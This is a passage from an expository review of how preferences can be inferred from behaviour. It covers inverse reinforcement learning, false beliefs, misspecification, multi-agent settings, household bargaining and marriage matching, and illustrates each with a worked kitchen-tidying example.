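| Rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer rises from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises from $0 to $6, slowly at first | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half. In the second row, the proposer believes the responder will accept an offer of x with probability x/(12 − x), for offers up to $6. A selfish proposer keeps 12 − x if the responder accepts, so they expect to earn x and therefore offer $6 out of self-interest.

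Economists usually deal with the problem of false beliefs by assuming rational expectations. Manski finds that implausible as a general rule, because people forming expectations face the same inference problems as the economists who study them. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, partly because they can't observe what a graduate would have earned without the degree, and teenagers can't observe it either. Manski shows that if teenagers ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

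In the kitchen example, too, a resident who is convinced that tidying is hopeless will rarely tidy, and so will rarely see evidence that they are wrong.

### Asking people what they expect

Manski proposes asking people what they expect. Economists had long distrusted such questions, preferring to believe what people do over what they say, but Manski found little scientific basis for this distrust. Older surveys asked whether an event was "very likely" or "fairly likely", and different people use those words for different probabilities. From the early 1990s, economists increasingly asked for percentages instead. People answered these questions as readily as verbal ones and used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, although sceptics had predicted that they would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100.

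In the kitchen, the learner would ask how likely a clean morning is after tidying and after resting. Answers of 90% and 20% would imply w = 1, and answers of 30% and 20% would imply w = 7. Rounding matters much more when the gap between the answers is small. If each answer could be off by 2.5 points, a 70-point gap puts w between 0.93 and 1.08, but a 10-point gap puts it between 4.7 and 14.

A researcher who measures one expectation and ignores the others could misjudge how strongly people respond to it, because people's expectations are correlated. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs*, surveyed households about ten subjects, including inflation, employment and survival, and found that three common factors account for 53% of the variation in the answers. In their model of saving and work, these correlations usually weaken the effect of any one expectation on behaviour.

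### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

If nobody has asked people what they believe, the learner can sometimes infer their beliefs from choices where it already knows what they want. Suppose a friend promises the resident a prize for every clean morning, worth 1 in the same units as w. A resident who believes the gap is 0.7 will tidy on 67% of nights, and one who believes it is 0.1 will tidy on 52%. The learner can work out the believed gap, b, from the increase in tidying, then use the ordinary nights to calculate w.

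Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on this principle. It takes people's actions in tasks with known rewards and finds the dynamics under which those actions would make most sense. One task is usually too few, because the method could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs must explain movement towards different goals. In simulations, the method recovered the false beliefs well enough for a standard IRL algorithm to learn accurate rewards in new tasks. An algorithm that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

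Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The method inferred that they expected a slower game. The researchers then had a computer replace each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed less, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not quite that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that a person may know the true dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard.

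*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) proves that a person's choices can identify both beliefs and preferences, even without tasks whose rewards are known, if the person faces a deadline and their beliefs don't change as it approaches. This wouldn't work in the usual kitchen, where tidying affects only the next morning, so b and w always appear multiplied together. But if a messy kitchen takes more work to tidy than a clean one, a clean kitchen also makes tomorrow's tidying easier, and the learner can measure this second benefit from tomorrow's choices.

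Under logit choice, having the option to tidy adds −log P(rest) to the value of an evening. Let D be how much larger this is when the kitchen is clean than when it is messy. D changes as the last night approaches, while the value of cleanliness itself does not. If resting has the same expected result after clean and messy evenings, and we ignore discounting, then

change in the log odds of tidying = b × change in the next evening's D.

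For example, suppose b is 0.5, a clean morning is worth 2, and tidying is worth −1 if the kitchen is messy and 0 if it is clean. The resident moves out after the last night and doesn't care how they leave the kitchen. The log odds of tidying that night are therefore −1 if the kitchen is messy and 0 if it is clean, which makes D 0.38. On the second-last night, the log odds if the kitchen is messy are 0.5 × (2 + 0.38) − 1 = 0.19, and D is 0.66. On the third-last, the log odds are 0.5 × (2 + 0.66) − 1 = 0.33. Between the third-last night and the second-last, these log odds fall by 0.14 while the next evening's D falls by 0.28, so the learner can calculate that b is 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5. But the tidying rate in a messy kitchen falls only from 58% to 55%, and the learner would need records of many similar residents to measure that reliably.

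The general theorem requires the learner to know the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, and what the person believes about at least one action in one state. When there is no deadline, it also requires another variable whose behaviour the person predicts correctly. Identifying the preferences also requires an anchor action, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

An and colleagues applied the method to American women's decisions about whether to work. They estimate that people with low incomes were too optimistic about their income rising, and people with high incomes too worried about it falling. With correct expectations, women on low and medium incomes would be more likely to work, and women on high incomes less likely. However, the researchers inferred these beliefs and did not compare them with what the women said they expected. If the model left out some reason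 for working, such as enjoying coworkers' company, its effect might appear in the estimates as a false belief.

A learner that sees only outcomes would first have to infer the choices. Hu and Xin's method could do this in principle, because it doesn't depend on what people believe. But it also relies on behaviour changing as a deadline approaches, so the same small change in the tidying rate would have to support both inferences.

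### Bounds for a person who may know more

People may also have information that the learner lacks. The resident might be able to tell from the state of the pans whether tidying will make a difference tonight. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) places no restrictions on what people know when they choose, so the data may only put bounds on their preferences.

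Suppose there are no taste shocks and the resident tidies whenever the expected benefit exceeds the effort of 0.7, which happens on half of all nights. On average they correctly expect tidying to raise the chance of a clean kitchen by 0.7, but on a given night their estimate could be anything from 0 to 1. Since the average is 0.7 and no estimate exceeds 1, the estimates on the nights they don't tidy must average at least 0.4. The estimate above which they tidy is therefore between 0.4 and 1, so w is between 0.7 and 1.75.

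This is a useful range for such a weak assumption, but it depends on the resident being right on average. If they might also underestimate tidying in general, we could conclude only that w is at least 0.7, provided they don't think tidying makes things worse.

### Wanting the opposite and choosing badly

In all of these examples, people do what seems best to them, apart from taste shocks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also drop this assumption. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and impatience. They suppose that the learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy, and ask which combinations of planner and reward could have produced that policy.

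The answer is that every reward could have, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Here are five explanations of a resident who tidies every night:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | w = 2, c = 1 |
| Takes the worst action | w = −2, c = −1 |
| Tidies whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for tidying, 0 for resting |
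| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for tidying, 0 for resting |

The second explanation reverses the first. If a planner p produces a policy from a reward R, then a planner that multiplies every reward by −1 before applying p produces the same policy from −R. The two minus signs cancel in every environment, so watching the resident in other kitchens wouldn't help distinguish the explanations. A robot that accepted the second explanation would conclude that the resident wants a mess and needs protecting from their habit of tidying. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, it does at least half as badly as it could under some possible reward.

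In other problems of this kind, scientists prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any such program into a program for the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the last three explanations in the table take only a few lines to write once we have the policy, so they are close to that minimum. The reversed explanation is about as short as the original because it adds only two minus signs.

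The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can express operations like "take the best action" briefly. They also sketch an argument that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

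The argument also requires the true planner and reward to be more complicated than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but leave as a conjecture. A realistic planner has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular account of someone's mistakes includes information that isn't in the policy. The conjecture could be wrong, since a brain might consist of a compact planner and a compact reward. The true and degenerate explanations would then be about equally simple, because the degenerate ones would be only a few lines longer. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one whether or not the conjecture holds.

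Looking inside the person might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob is betting with great confidence. She stays in, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident betting, that he will win. If we could read her reasoning like a computer program, we could see whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob, but only if we already knew which parts of the program represented each.

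### Are modest assumptions enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that is enough to infer preferences.

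Some of the strange explanations are easy to exclude. We can rule out the second one in the table by assuming that the resident takes the better action more often than the worse one. But for a resident who tidies on 60% of nights, this assumption implies only that tidying is worth the effort to them. We still can't infer by how much, or whether they care about the result.

A stronger approach is to list the mistakes people are likely to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and for a kind of impatience that makes nearby temptations hard to resist. In its main example, a woman sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The model infers that she probably preferred the café when she set out, or else that her choices are very noisy. Another woman takes a longer route to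 the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

In a third example, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, while a model without this kind of impatience infers that they prefer doughnuts. That probability is not much better than a coin toss, but it rises if the researcher initially assumes that very noisy choices are less likely. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the first two walks, after showing them evidence that both women liked the café. The most popular explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it. This agreement with the model supports the idea that people share assumptions about mistakes, but nobody could check whether those assumptions were true, because the women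 were imaginary.

Researchers have also tried to learn from data what mistakes people make. Skalse and Abate review this work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found serious practical difficulties. They also report that Lawrence Chan and others tested many models of bias from psychology, and found that wrong models could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

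So far, this evidence supports inferring preferences under strong assumptions more than under modest ones. Reddy and colleagues' method worked because they knew what people wanted in the training tasks, and Evans and colleagues' method worked because they supplied a short list of possible mistakes. None of these studies recovered a real person's preferences from a general assumption of near-rationality and then confirmed them independently.

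### How wrong can a nearly right model be?

Any usable model of people will be slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much such errors can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rewards. They prove that if the learner has the discount factor or the dynamics wrong, however slightly, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more.

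Suppose a resident tidies the kitchen on 60% of nights and the true gap is 0.7, but the learner thinks it is 0.71. The learner will look for pairs that satisfy 0.71w − c = 0.4. One such pair is w = 2 and c = 1.02, which gives tidying a net value of 0.38 at the true gap, so the learner is nearly right. But w = 100 and c = 70.6 fits just as well, and at the true gap it gives tidying a net value of −0.6. The learner would then conclude that the resident is better off resting. The error in net value is 0.01 times w, and the observed choices don't limit how large w can be.

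These are worst cases, which depend on the learner picking an extreme reward from the ones that fit. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might rule such cases out, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In this example, a learner with good reason to think w is below 10 would be off by at most 0.1.

They also prove that small errors in the policy can lead to large errors in the reward. In the kitchen example, this result is less worrying than the ones about discounting and dynamics.

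A resident who tidies on 50.1% of nights and one who tidies on 49.9% have opposite preferences about tidying, and a small sampling error could make the learner confuse them. But both are almost indifferent, so acting on the wrong preference would do little harm. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this mistake as a complete reversal.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a learner that is wrong about how noisy the choices are will still rank policies correctly, because the error only changes the units of the reward. This no longer holds if the learner knows part of the reward from another source. For example, with c fixed at 1 and a tidying rate of 60%, w is 2.0 if the taste shocks have a scale of 1, and 2.6 if they have a scale of 2.

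Errors in the dynamics distort the estimate of w more when choices are hidden, because the learner uses the dynamics twice, first to infer the choices from the outcomes and then to infer w from the choices. For the same resident, with c = 1 and a clean kitchen on 62% of mornings, a learner that uses 0.85 for q1 instead of the correct 0.9 would overestimate w by about 8% if it had data on the choices. With only the outcomes, it also overestimates how often the resident tidies, and so overestimates w by 23%.

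### Tonight and next week

Most of these models use exponential discounting, which has a constant discount factor. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym and exercise. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

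A person who doesn't foresee this will join and never exercise. Someone who foresees it won't join, and someone who can stick to a plan will join and exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, a learner that watches such people can't always tell what they would do under a different discount rule. Even if the learner knows exactly how they discount, different policies can be best for someone more patient under rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well.

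The discount rule also affects what counts as helping. Suppose a resident tidies half the time, with c = 0.7, and a clean morning is worth 2 when it arrives but 1 the night before. They would be just as undecided about a plan to tidy next week if they discount exponentially, but they would favour the plan if they discount hyperbolically with k = 1, because one more night's delay hardly matters from a week away. The record of ordinary nights is the same under both rules, yet a robot that offered to hold them to the plan would be helping only if they discount hyperbolically.

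### Mistakes that leave no trace

People often reveal a false belief by trying something that doesn't work. Suppose the resident has w = 2 and c = 1, and cleans with a spray that they think works 90% of the time. The spray does nothing, so the kitchen is clean on 20% of mornings whether they use it or not. A camera would show them spraying on 60% of nights to no effect. They might enjoy spraying, but a learner would have good reason to suspect that they want a clean kitchen and are wrong about the spray.

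The morning observations show only that the kitchen is usually messy. A learner that assumes tidying works as usual will infer that the resident never tidies, and so cares very little about cleanliness or hates the work. A learner that accounts for the spray being useless avoids this mistake, but it can't determine from the mornings whether the resident ever tries to tidy.

More frequent observations can reveal some mistakes that are not visible in the final outcome. In Lunar Lander, the physics is known, so we could infer roughly when the player fired the thrusters from a detailed record of the spacecraft's position, but not from a photograph of the wreck. Similarly, a record of the woman's position at every step would show her walking towards the café before she turned aside, but a record of where she ate would list only the doughnut shop.

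## What if several people made the outcome, or cared how it came about?

So far one person has used the kitchen. When two people share it, a learner can know exactly what tidying does and still not know which of them wanted the kitchen clean. Even someone who lives alone may care about things other than the state of the room, such as who cleaned it.

### Two consents, one agreement

Two flatmates hire a cleaner for the week only if both agree, and the learner sees a cleaner one week in four. If the flatmates decide independently, their rates of agreement multiply to 0.25. Each may agree half the time, or either one may always agree while the other agrees a quarter of the time. Under logit choice, someone who agrees half the time is indifferent, and someone who agrees a quarter of the time is opposed, with a net value of −1.1 for hiring. The learner can't tell from these outcomes whether either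 flatmate is opposed, or which one.

Poirier (2014), in *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit*, extends a 1980 model in which a researcher sees only whether the answers to two yes-or-no decisions were both yes. To separate the decisions, the researcher needs a variable that affects one but not the other. According to Stata's user guide to *bivariate probit with partial observability*, the data may not identify the model when the same variables enter both decisions.

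Visits from the first flatmate's parents might help separate the two flatmates' consent rates. If the flatmates hire a cleaner in half of the weeks before a visit, and the second flatmate doesn't care about the parents, the first flatmate's consent rate must double before visits. That rate is therefore at most 50% in ordinary weeks, so the second flatmate's is at least 50%. If the first flatmate always agrees to a cleaner before a visit, the second flatmate's rate is exactly 50%.

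This reasoning assumes that the flatmates decide independently, but they may discuss the cleaner first. If they do, then even if we know that one of them agrees half the time, the other's rate could be anywhere between 25% and 75%.

### One shopping basket

Surveys often record what a household bought but not which member used it. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) ask in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* when such purchases reveal the members' separate preferences. They assume that the household's decisions are Pareto-efficient, so no other use of the money would make one member better off without making another worse off. Under standard conditions, such a household behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with more weight on members with more bargaining power.

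Take a couple who spend their leisure budget on books and music, each for their own use. Let a1 and a2 be the shares that each would spend on books if they controlled all the money, and let λ be the first partner's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. If their utilities are logarithmic, the share the couple spends on books is

λa1 + (1 − λ)a2.

This has the same form as the equation for clean mornings and the same problem. A share of 40% fits two people who would each spend 40%, partners with equal power who would spend 60% and 20%, or a partner with three quarters of the power who would spend 50% and another who would spend 10%.

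Chiappori and Ekeland prove that purchases don't identify the general model, but that a simple exclusion restriction is enough in nearly all cases. If each member has at least one good that they don't consume, the household's demand identifies the parts of the model that matter for each member's welfare.

Suppose only the first partner reads, only the second buys music, and both buy clothes. The second partner then gets a pay rise, which shifts bargaining power but not tastes. Books fall from 30% to 25% of the couple's spending, and music rises from 16% to 20%. Let b be the share of their own money that the first partner spends on books, and n the share that the second spends on music. The second partner gained exactly the power that the first lost, so b/n = 5/4. Their shares of power before the rise must add up to 1, so 0.30/b + 0.16/n = 1. Solving these equations gives b = 0.5 and n = 0.4,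 so the first partner had 60% of the power before the rise and 50% after it.

Without the pay rise, the shares of 30% and 16% would also have fitted equal partners with b = 0.6 and n = 0.32. So in this example the learner needs both the exclusive goods and a change in power. In the example that accompanies their theorem, Chiappori and Ekeland likewise let bargaining power vary with income and another variable. The learner also has to know which partner reads, and a pile of books in a shared flat wouldn't show that.

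### Who marries whom

Both people must agree to a marriage, and each can offer the other something in return, such as more of the income or less of the housework. Researchers rarely see these transfers. In *Who Marries Whom and Why*, Choo and Siow (2006) worked out what can be learned about preferences from the pattern of marriages alone.

With 60 ages for men and 60 for women, there are up to 7,200 preferences to estimate, because men of each age may value women of each age differently, and vice versa. The researcher has only 3,720 numbers to estimate them from, which are the counts of men and women at each age and of marriages between each pair of ages.

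Choo and Siow use logit choice. For a given type of man and type of woman, let α be his gain from the marriage compared with staying single, γ hers, and τ the transfer from him to her. If there are M such marriages, and Sm men and Sw women of these types stay single, then

ln(M/Sm) = α − τ, and ln(M/Sw) = γ + τ.

Adding the equations removes the transfer:

α + γ = ln(M²/(Sm × Sw)).

The data therefore show the couple's joint gain and each partner's net gain after the transfer, but not how much either partner valued the marriage before the transfer. With 100 marriages, 400 single men and 25 single women, the men's net gain is −1.39, the women's is 1.39, and the joint gain is zero. There may be no transfers, with men disliking marriage as much as women like it. Or neither sex may care about marriage for its own sake, and each husband may give up 1.39 to his wife because women are scarce. A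 learner that treated the net gains as tastes would be right only if the transfers were zero.

Between 1970 and 1980, the number of unmarried men in Choo and Siow's US data rose by 46% and the number of unmarried women by 39%, but marriages rose by only 6.5% between 1971/72 and 1981/82. Choo and Siow estimate that the joint gain from marriage fell substantially for young adults, and that the partial legalisation of abortion by 1970 could explain up to 20% of the fall. They can't tell from these estimates whether men or women had become less keen to marry.

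The logit assumption can be relaxed. *Cupid's Invisible Hand* (Galichon and Salanié, 2020) derives formulas for the joint gain under a wide class of other taste distributions. The researcher still has to choose the distribution, because the record of who matched with whom can't identify it separately, though data on the transfers often can (Salanié, 2015, *Identification in Separable Matching with Observed Transfers*).

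Even the existence of transfers is partly an assumption. Chiappori and Salanie (2018) describe a proof that if the researcher observes everything about people that matters for matching, any pattern of matches that fits some preferences with transfers also fits some preferences without them. *The Economics of the Family* points out that with finitely many people, theory generally determines who marries whom but not how spouses split the gains. If the population is one man and one woman, and marriage is worth 10 to them jointly, they could divide the 10 in any way that leaves both at least as well off as staying single.

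### When each person responds to the other

Flatmates also adjust to each other's habits. Suppose the kitchen is clean if either of them tidies and messy otherwise. Tidying then helps only on nights when the other person rests, so its net value is w times the chance that the other rests, minus c.

Suppose the effort of tidying, c, is 1 for both flatmates, and the kitchen is clean on 75% of mornings. If each tidies on half of all nights, both have w = 2. But the kitchen would be clean just as often if the first tidied on 70% of nights and the second on only one night in six. The first would then have a w of about 2.2 and the second about −2.0. Taste shocks alone would make a person with w = 0 tidy on 27% of nights, so the second flatmate, who tidies less often than that, would rather have a mess. Even a learner who knows the dynamics and the effort of tidying therefore can't tell from how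 often the kitchen is clean whether both flatmates want it clean.

A camera would show who tidied. Multi-agent IRL studies what a learner could infer from such footage, usually assuming that people are in equilibrium, meaning that each responds as well as they can to the others. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that a constant reward still fits any behaviour.

Ruling out constant rewards leaves a problem that doesn't arise for a person alone. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare. If the learner sees both hunting stag, it can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other kept hunting stag. It learns nothing about payoffs when the other hunts hare. These three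 sets of payoffs all fit:

| A hunter's payoff | Both hunt stag | Stag, other hunts hare | Hare, other hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First alternative | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second alternative | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 |

In the original game, a hunter whose partner switched to hare would want to switch too. Under either alternative, the hunter would keep hunting stag. A learner that picked the wrong row would predict correctly while both hunted stag, but would mispredict how one hunter would respond if the other switched to hare.

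Logit choice helps, because each hunter then sometimes hunts hare and the other takes this into account. In one of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, the hunters have the same payoffs but one chooses more noisily, so that one hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Because their partners hunt stag at different rates, the learner gets two different equations. If it knows how noisy each hunter is and that their payoffs are the same, it can work out that stag is worth 3 more than hare when the partner hunts stag, and 1 less when the partner hunts hare.

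If the payoffs may differ, each person's choices reveal only the average reward of each action, weighted by how often the other person takes each of theirs. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the learner can learn more if rewards split into one part that depends on a person's own action and another that depends on the other person's. Rewards in the shared kitchen don't split this way, because tidying is worth w − c if the other flatmate rests but only −c if the other flatmate tidies too.

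Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are somewhat easier because both players' choices are evidence about the same payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the players have m and n actions, their logit choices give m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, there are four equations for a table of nine payoffs, so the learner needs a theory that generates the table from at most four numbers. It can recover those numbers exactly when enough of the equations are independent.

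More footage of the same habits doesn't add equations. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games where a leader, such as a ranger, commits to a strategy and a follower, such as a poacher, responds. They prove that in some games, a learner who sees responses to only one patrol strategy can't reliably find a good one, however long it watches. Their method varies the patrols to see how the poachers react. In the kitchen, a month with one flatmate away would provide similar evidence by showing how much the other tidied when nobody else was going to.

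### Tidying for someone else's sake

One flatmate may also tidy because the other likes a clean kitchen. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by multiplying the other people's average reward by an altruism level and adding the result to the person's own reward. The level is zero for someone selfish and negative for someone spiteful. A flatmate who acts as if a clean kitchen were worth 2 may value it at 2 themselves, or they may not care about it but have an altruism level of 1 and live with someone who values it at 2.

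The two explanations predict different behaviour when the flatmate moves in with someone who doesn't mind a mess. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each person in two groups is enough to identify everyone's altruism exactly, and their own rewards up to a constant, if behaviour differs enough between the groups. They assume that people know each other's rewards and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone else.

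They tested the idea in a simulated restaurant kitchen where two of three slightly spiteful chefs worked at a time. Their method's error in estimating the chefs' own rewards was 0.016 when it had data from all three pairs and 0.225 when it had data from one pair, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner and made the AI more altruistic. When the AI used an older method's estimates, the added altruism didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes hurt, because the AI was pursuing things the chef didn't want.

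All of these methods use recorded actions, and the mornings alone wouldn't show which flatmate had tidied.

### The most comfortable chair

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that a person's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it, and not only on the resulting state of the world. It distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but wouldn't rush to take it themselves. The guest ends up in the same chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same.

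Effort is the most familiar part of the process, but people can also care about who does the work. A parent may value a clean kitchen only because their teenager cleaned it. A robot that had inferred a reward for clean kitchens from how the kitchen looked each morning might clean it at four, before the teenager could. The robot's reward would then be higher every morning, but the parent would have lost what they wanted.

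Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether people care about more than final results. They used small versions of the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The proposer chose between two ways of dividing 10 points. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the other varied from game to game.

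| What the proposer could have offered instead (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| Nothing different | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Accepting the 8/2 offer gave the same payoffs in every row, and so did rejecting it. If responders had cared only about final payoffs, the four rejection rates should have been about equal. Instead, responders were nearly five times as likely to reject 8/2 when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. Falk and colleagues conclude that theories of fairness based only on final payoffs can't fully explain this behaviour. Those theories may still explain part of it, since 18% rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice.

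If reward depends only on the end state, accepting 8/2 has the same advantage over rejecting it in every game. Under logit choice, however, responders' decisions imply an advantage of 0.2 when the proposer's alternative was 5/5 and 2.3 when it was 10/0, so no single number fits. A learner that pooled the four games would find a rejection rate of about 25% and infer an advantage of 1.1. It would overestimate how readily people accept 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5 and underestimate it when the alternative was 10/0.

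### Can the state include its own history?

The usual reply is that the modeller has defined the states too narrowly. "8/2 when 5/5 was possible" and "8/2 when 10/0 was possible" can be separate states with separate rewards, and so can "clean because the teenager tidied" and "clean because the robot did". With enough history in the state, a reward on states can represent any preference about process. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from social behaviour, relies on a limited version of this. When the result of each choice is certain and the resulting state records who chose what, as it can in a prisoner's dilemma, rewards for actions can be rewritten as rewards for the states they lead to.

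The reply is mathematically correct, but it undoes much of what the learner had gained by assuming a state-only reward. For the resident who tidied on 60% of nights, that assumption set c to zero, which gave w = 0.57. If the state also records whether the resident tidied, a dislike of tidying becomes a lower reward for the two states in which they did. The reward is still state-only, but every pair (w, c) on the line 0.7w − c = 0.4 fits again, even with a camera.

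A state that records everything also makes prediction impossible without further assumptions. Each night has four possible records, because the resident either tidied or rested and the kitchen ended up clean or messy. After 30 nights there are more than a billion billion possible histories. The learner has seen only one of them, and the reward for that history need not be related to the reward for the next. So the modeller has to decide which parts of the past matter, for example that it matters who tidied but not in what order they washed the pans. That decision is an assumption about what people value.

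Including the history in the outcome helps only if the learner can observe that history. Falk and colleagues knew what each proposer could have offered because they had set the options themselves. A list of final payments would show 8/2 or 0/0, and a payment of 0/0 wouldn't show which offer the responder had refused or what else the proposer could have offered. Similarly, the morning photograph of a clean kitchen doesn't show who tidied it, so calling the state "clean because the teenager tidied" doesn't help a learner that sees only "clean".

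A camera would fill part of the gap by showing the teenager at the sink. It might not show whether they had offered to tidy or had been told they'd lose their phone if they didn't, and the parent may care about that too.

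## What do further environments and other data add?

No record from the usual kitchen, with or without a camera, could distinguish the indifferent resident (w = 0, c = 0) from the one whose love of a clean kitchen is offset by a hatred of tidying (w = 10, c = 7). Both have a clean kitchen on 55% of mornings.

Suppose each of them moves to a flat with a worse kitchen, where tidying raises the chance of a clean morning only from 0.2 to 0.5. The indifferent resident still tidies half the time, so the clean rate is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. For the other resident, the net value of tidying is now 0.3 × 10 − 7 = −4, so they tidy on 1.8% of nights and have a clean kitchen on about 20.5% of mornings. A hundred mornings would usually be enough for the learner to tell the two apart without observing whether they tidy.

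The same comparison gives numbers for any resident. Let g1 and g2 be the gaps between q1 and q0 in the two kitchens, and L1 and L2 the log odds of tidying that the learner works out from the two clean rates. Then

w = (L1 − L2)/(g1 − g2), and c = g1w − L1.

A resident with w = 2 and c = 1 has clean rates of 62% and 32%. These give log odds of 0.4 and −0.4, so w is 0.8/0.4 = 2.

The second kitchen has to change how much tidying helps. If it only made every morning messier, with q1 at 0.75 and q0 at 0.05, the gap between them would still be 0.7 and the learner would get the same equation.

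The learner also has to know the dynamics of both kitchens. If resting in the new kitchen really leaves it clean 34.5% of the time, and tidying 64.5%, the resident with w = 10 has a clean kitchen on 35% of mornings. A learner that believed the original figures would mistake this resident for the indifferent one. Moving the resident through more kitchens with unknown dynamics doesn't help, because each adds one equation and two unknowns.

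### Letting the learner design the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a learner could find out about an agent's reward if it chose the environments itself. They assume that the agent always takes the best action and that reward depends only on the state. No experiment can remove all the ambiguity, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes what the agent does. They call this kind of ambiguity representational and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They call the rest experimental, because another environment could remove it.

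In one of their examples, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it must value y, and the distances show roughly how much compared with x.

A learner with complete control of the dynamics needs very few experiments. It first finds the best and worst states by knockout, letting the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Then, in each remaining state, it lets the agent choose between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. Each choice halves the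 range of possible values for that state, and the learner can test every state in the same experiment. For a thousand states, it needs about 30 experiments to locate every value to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst.

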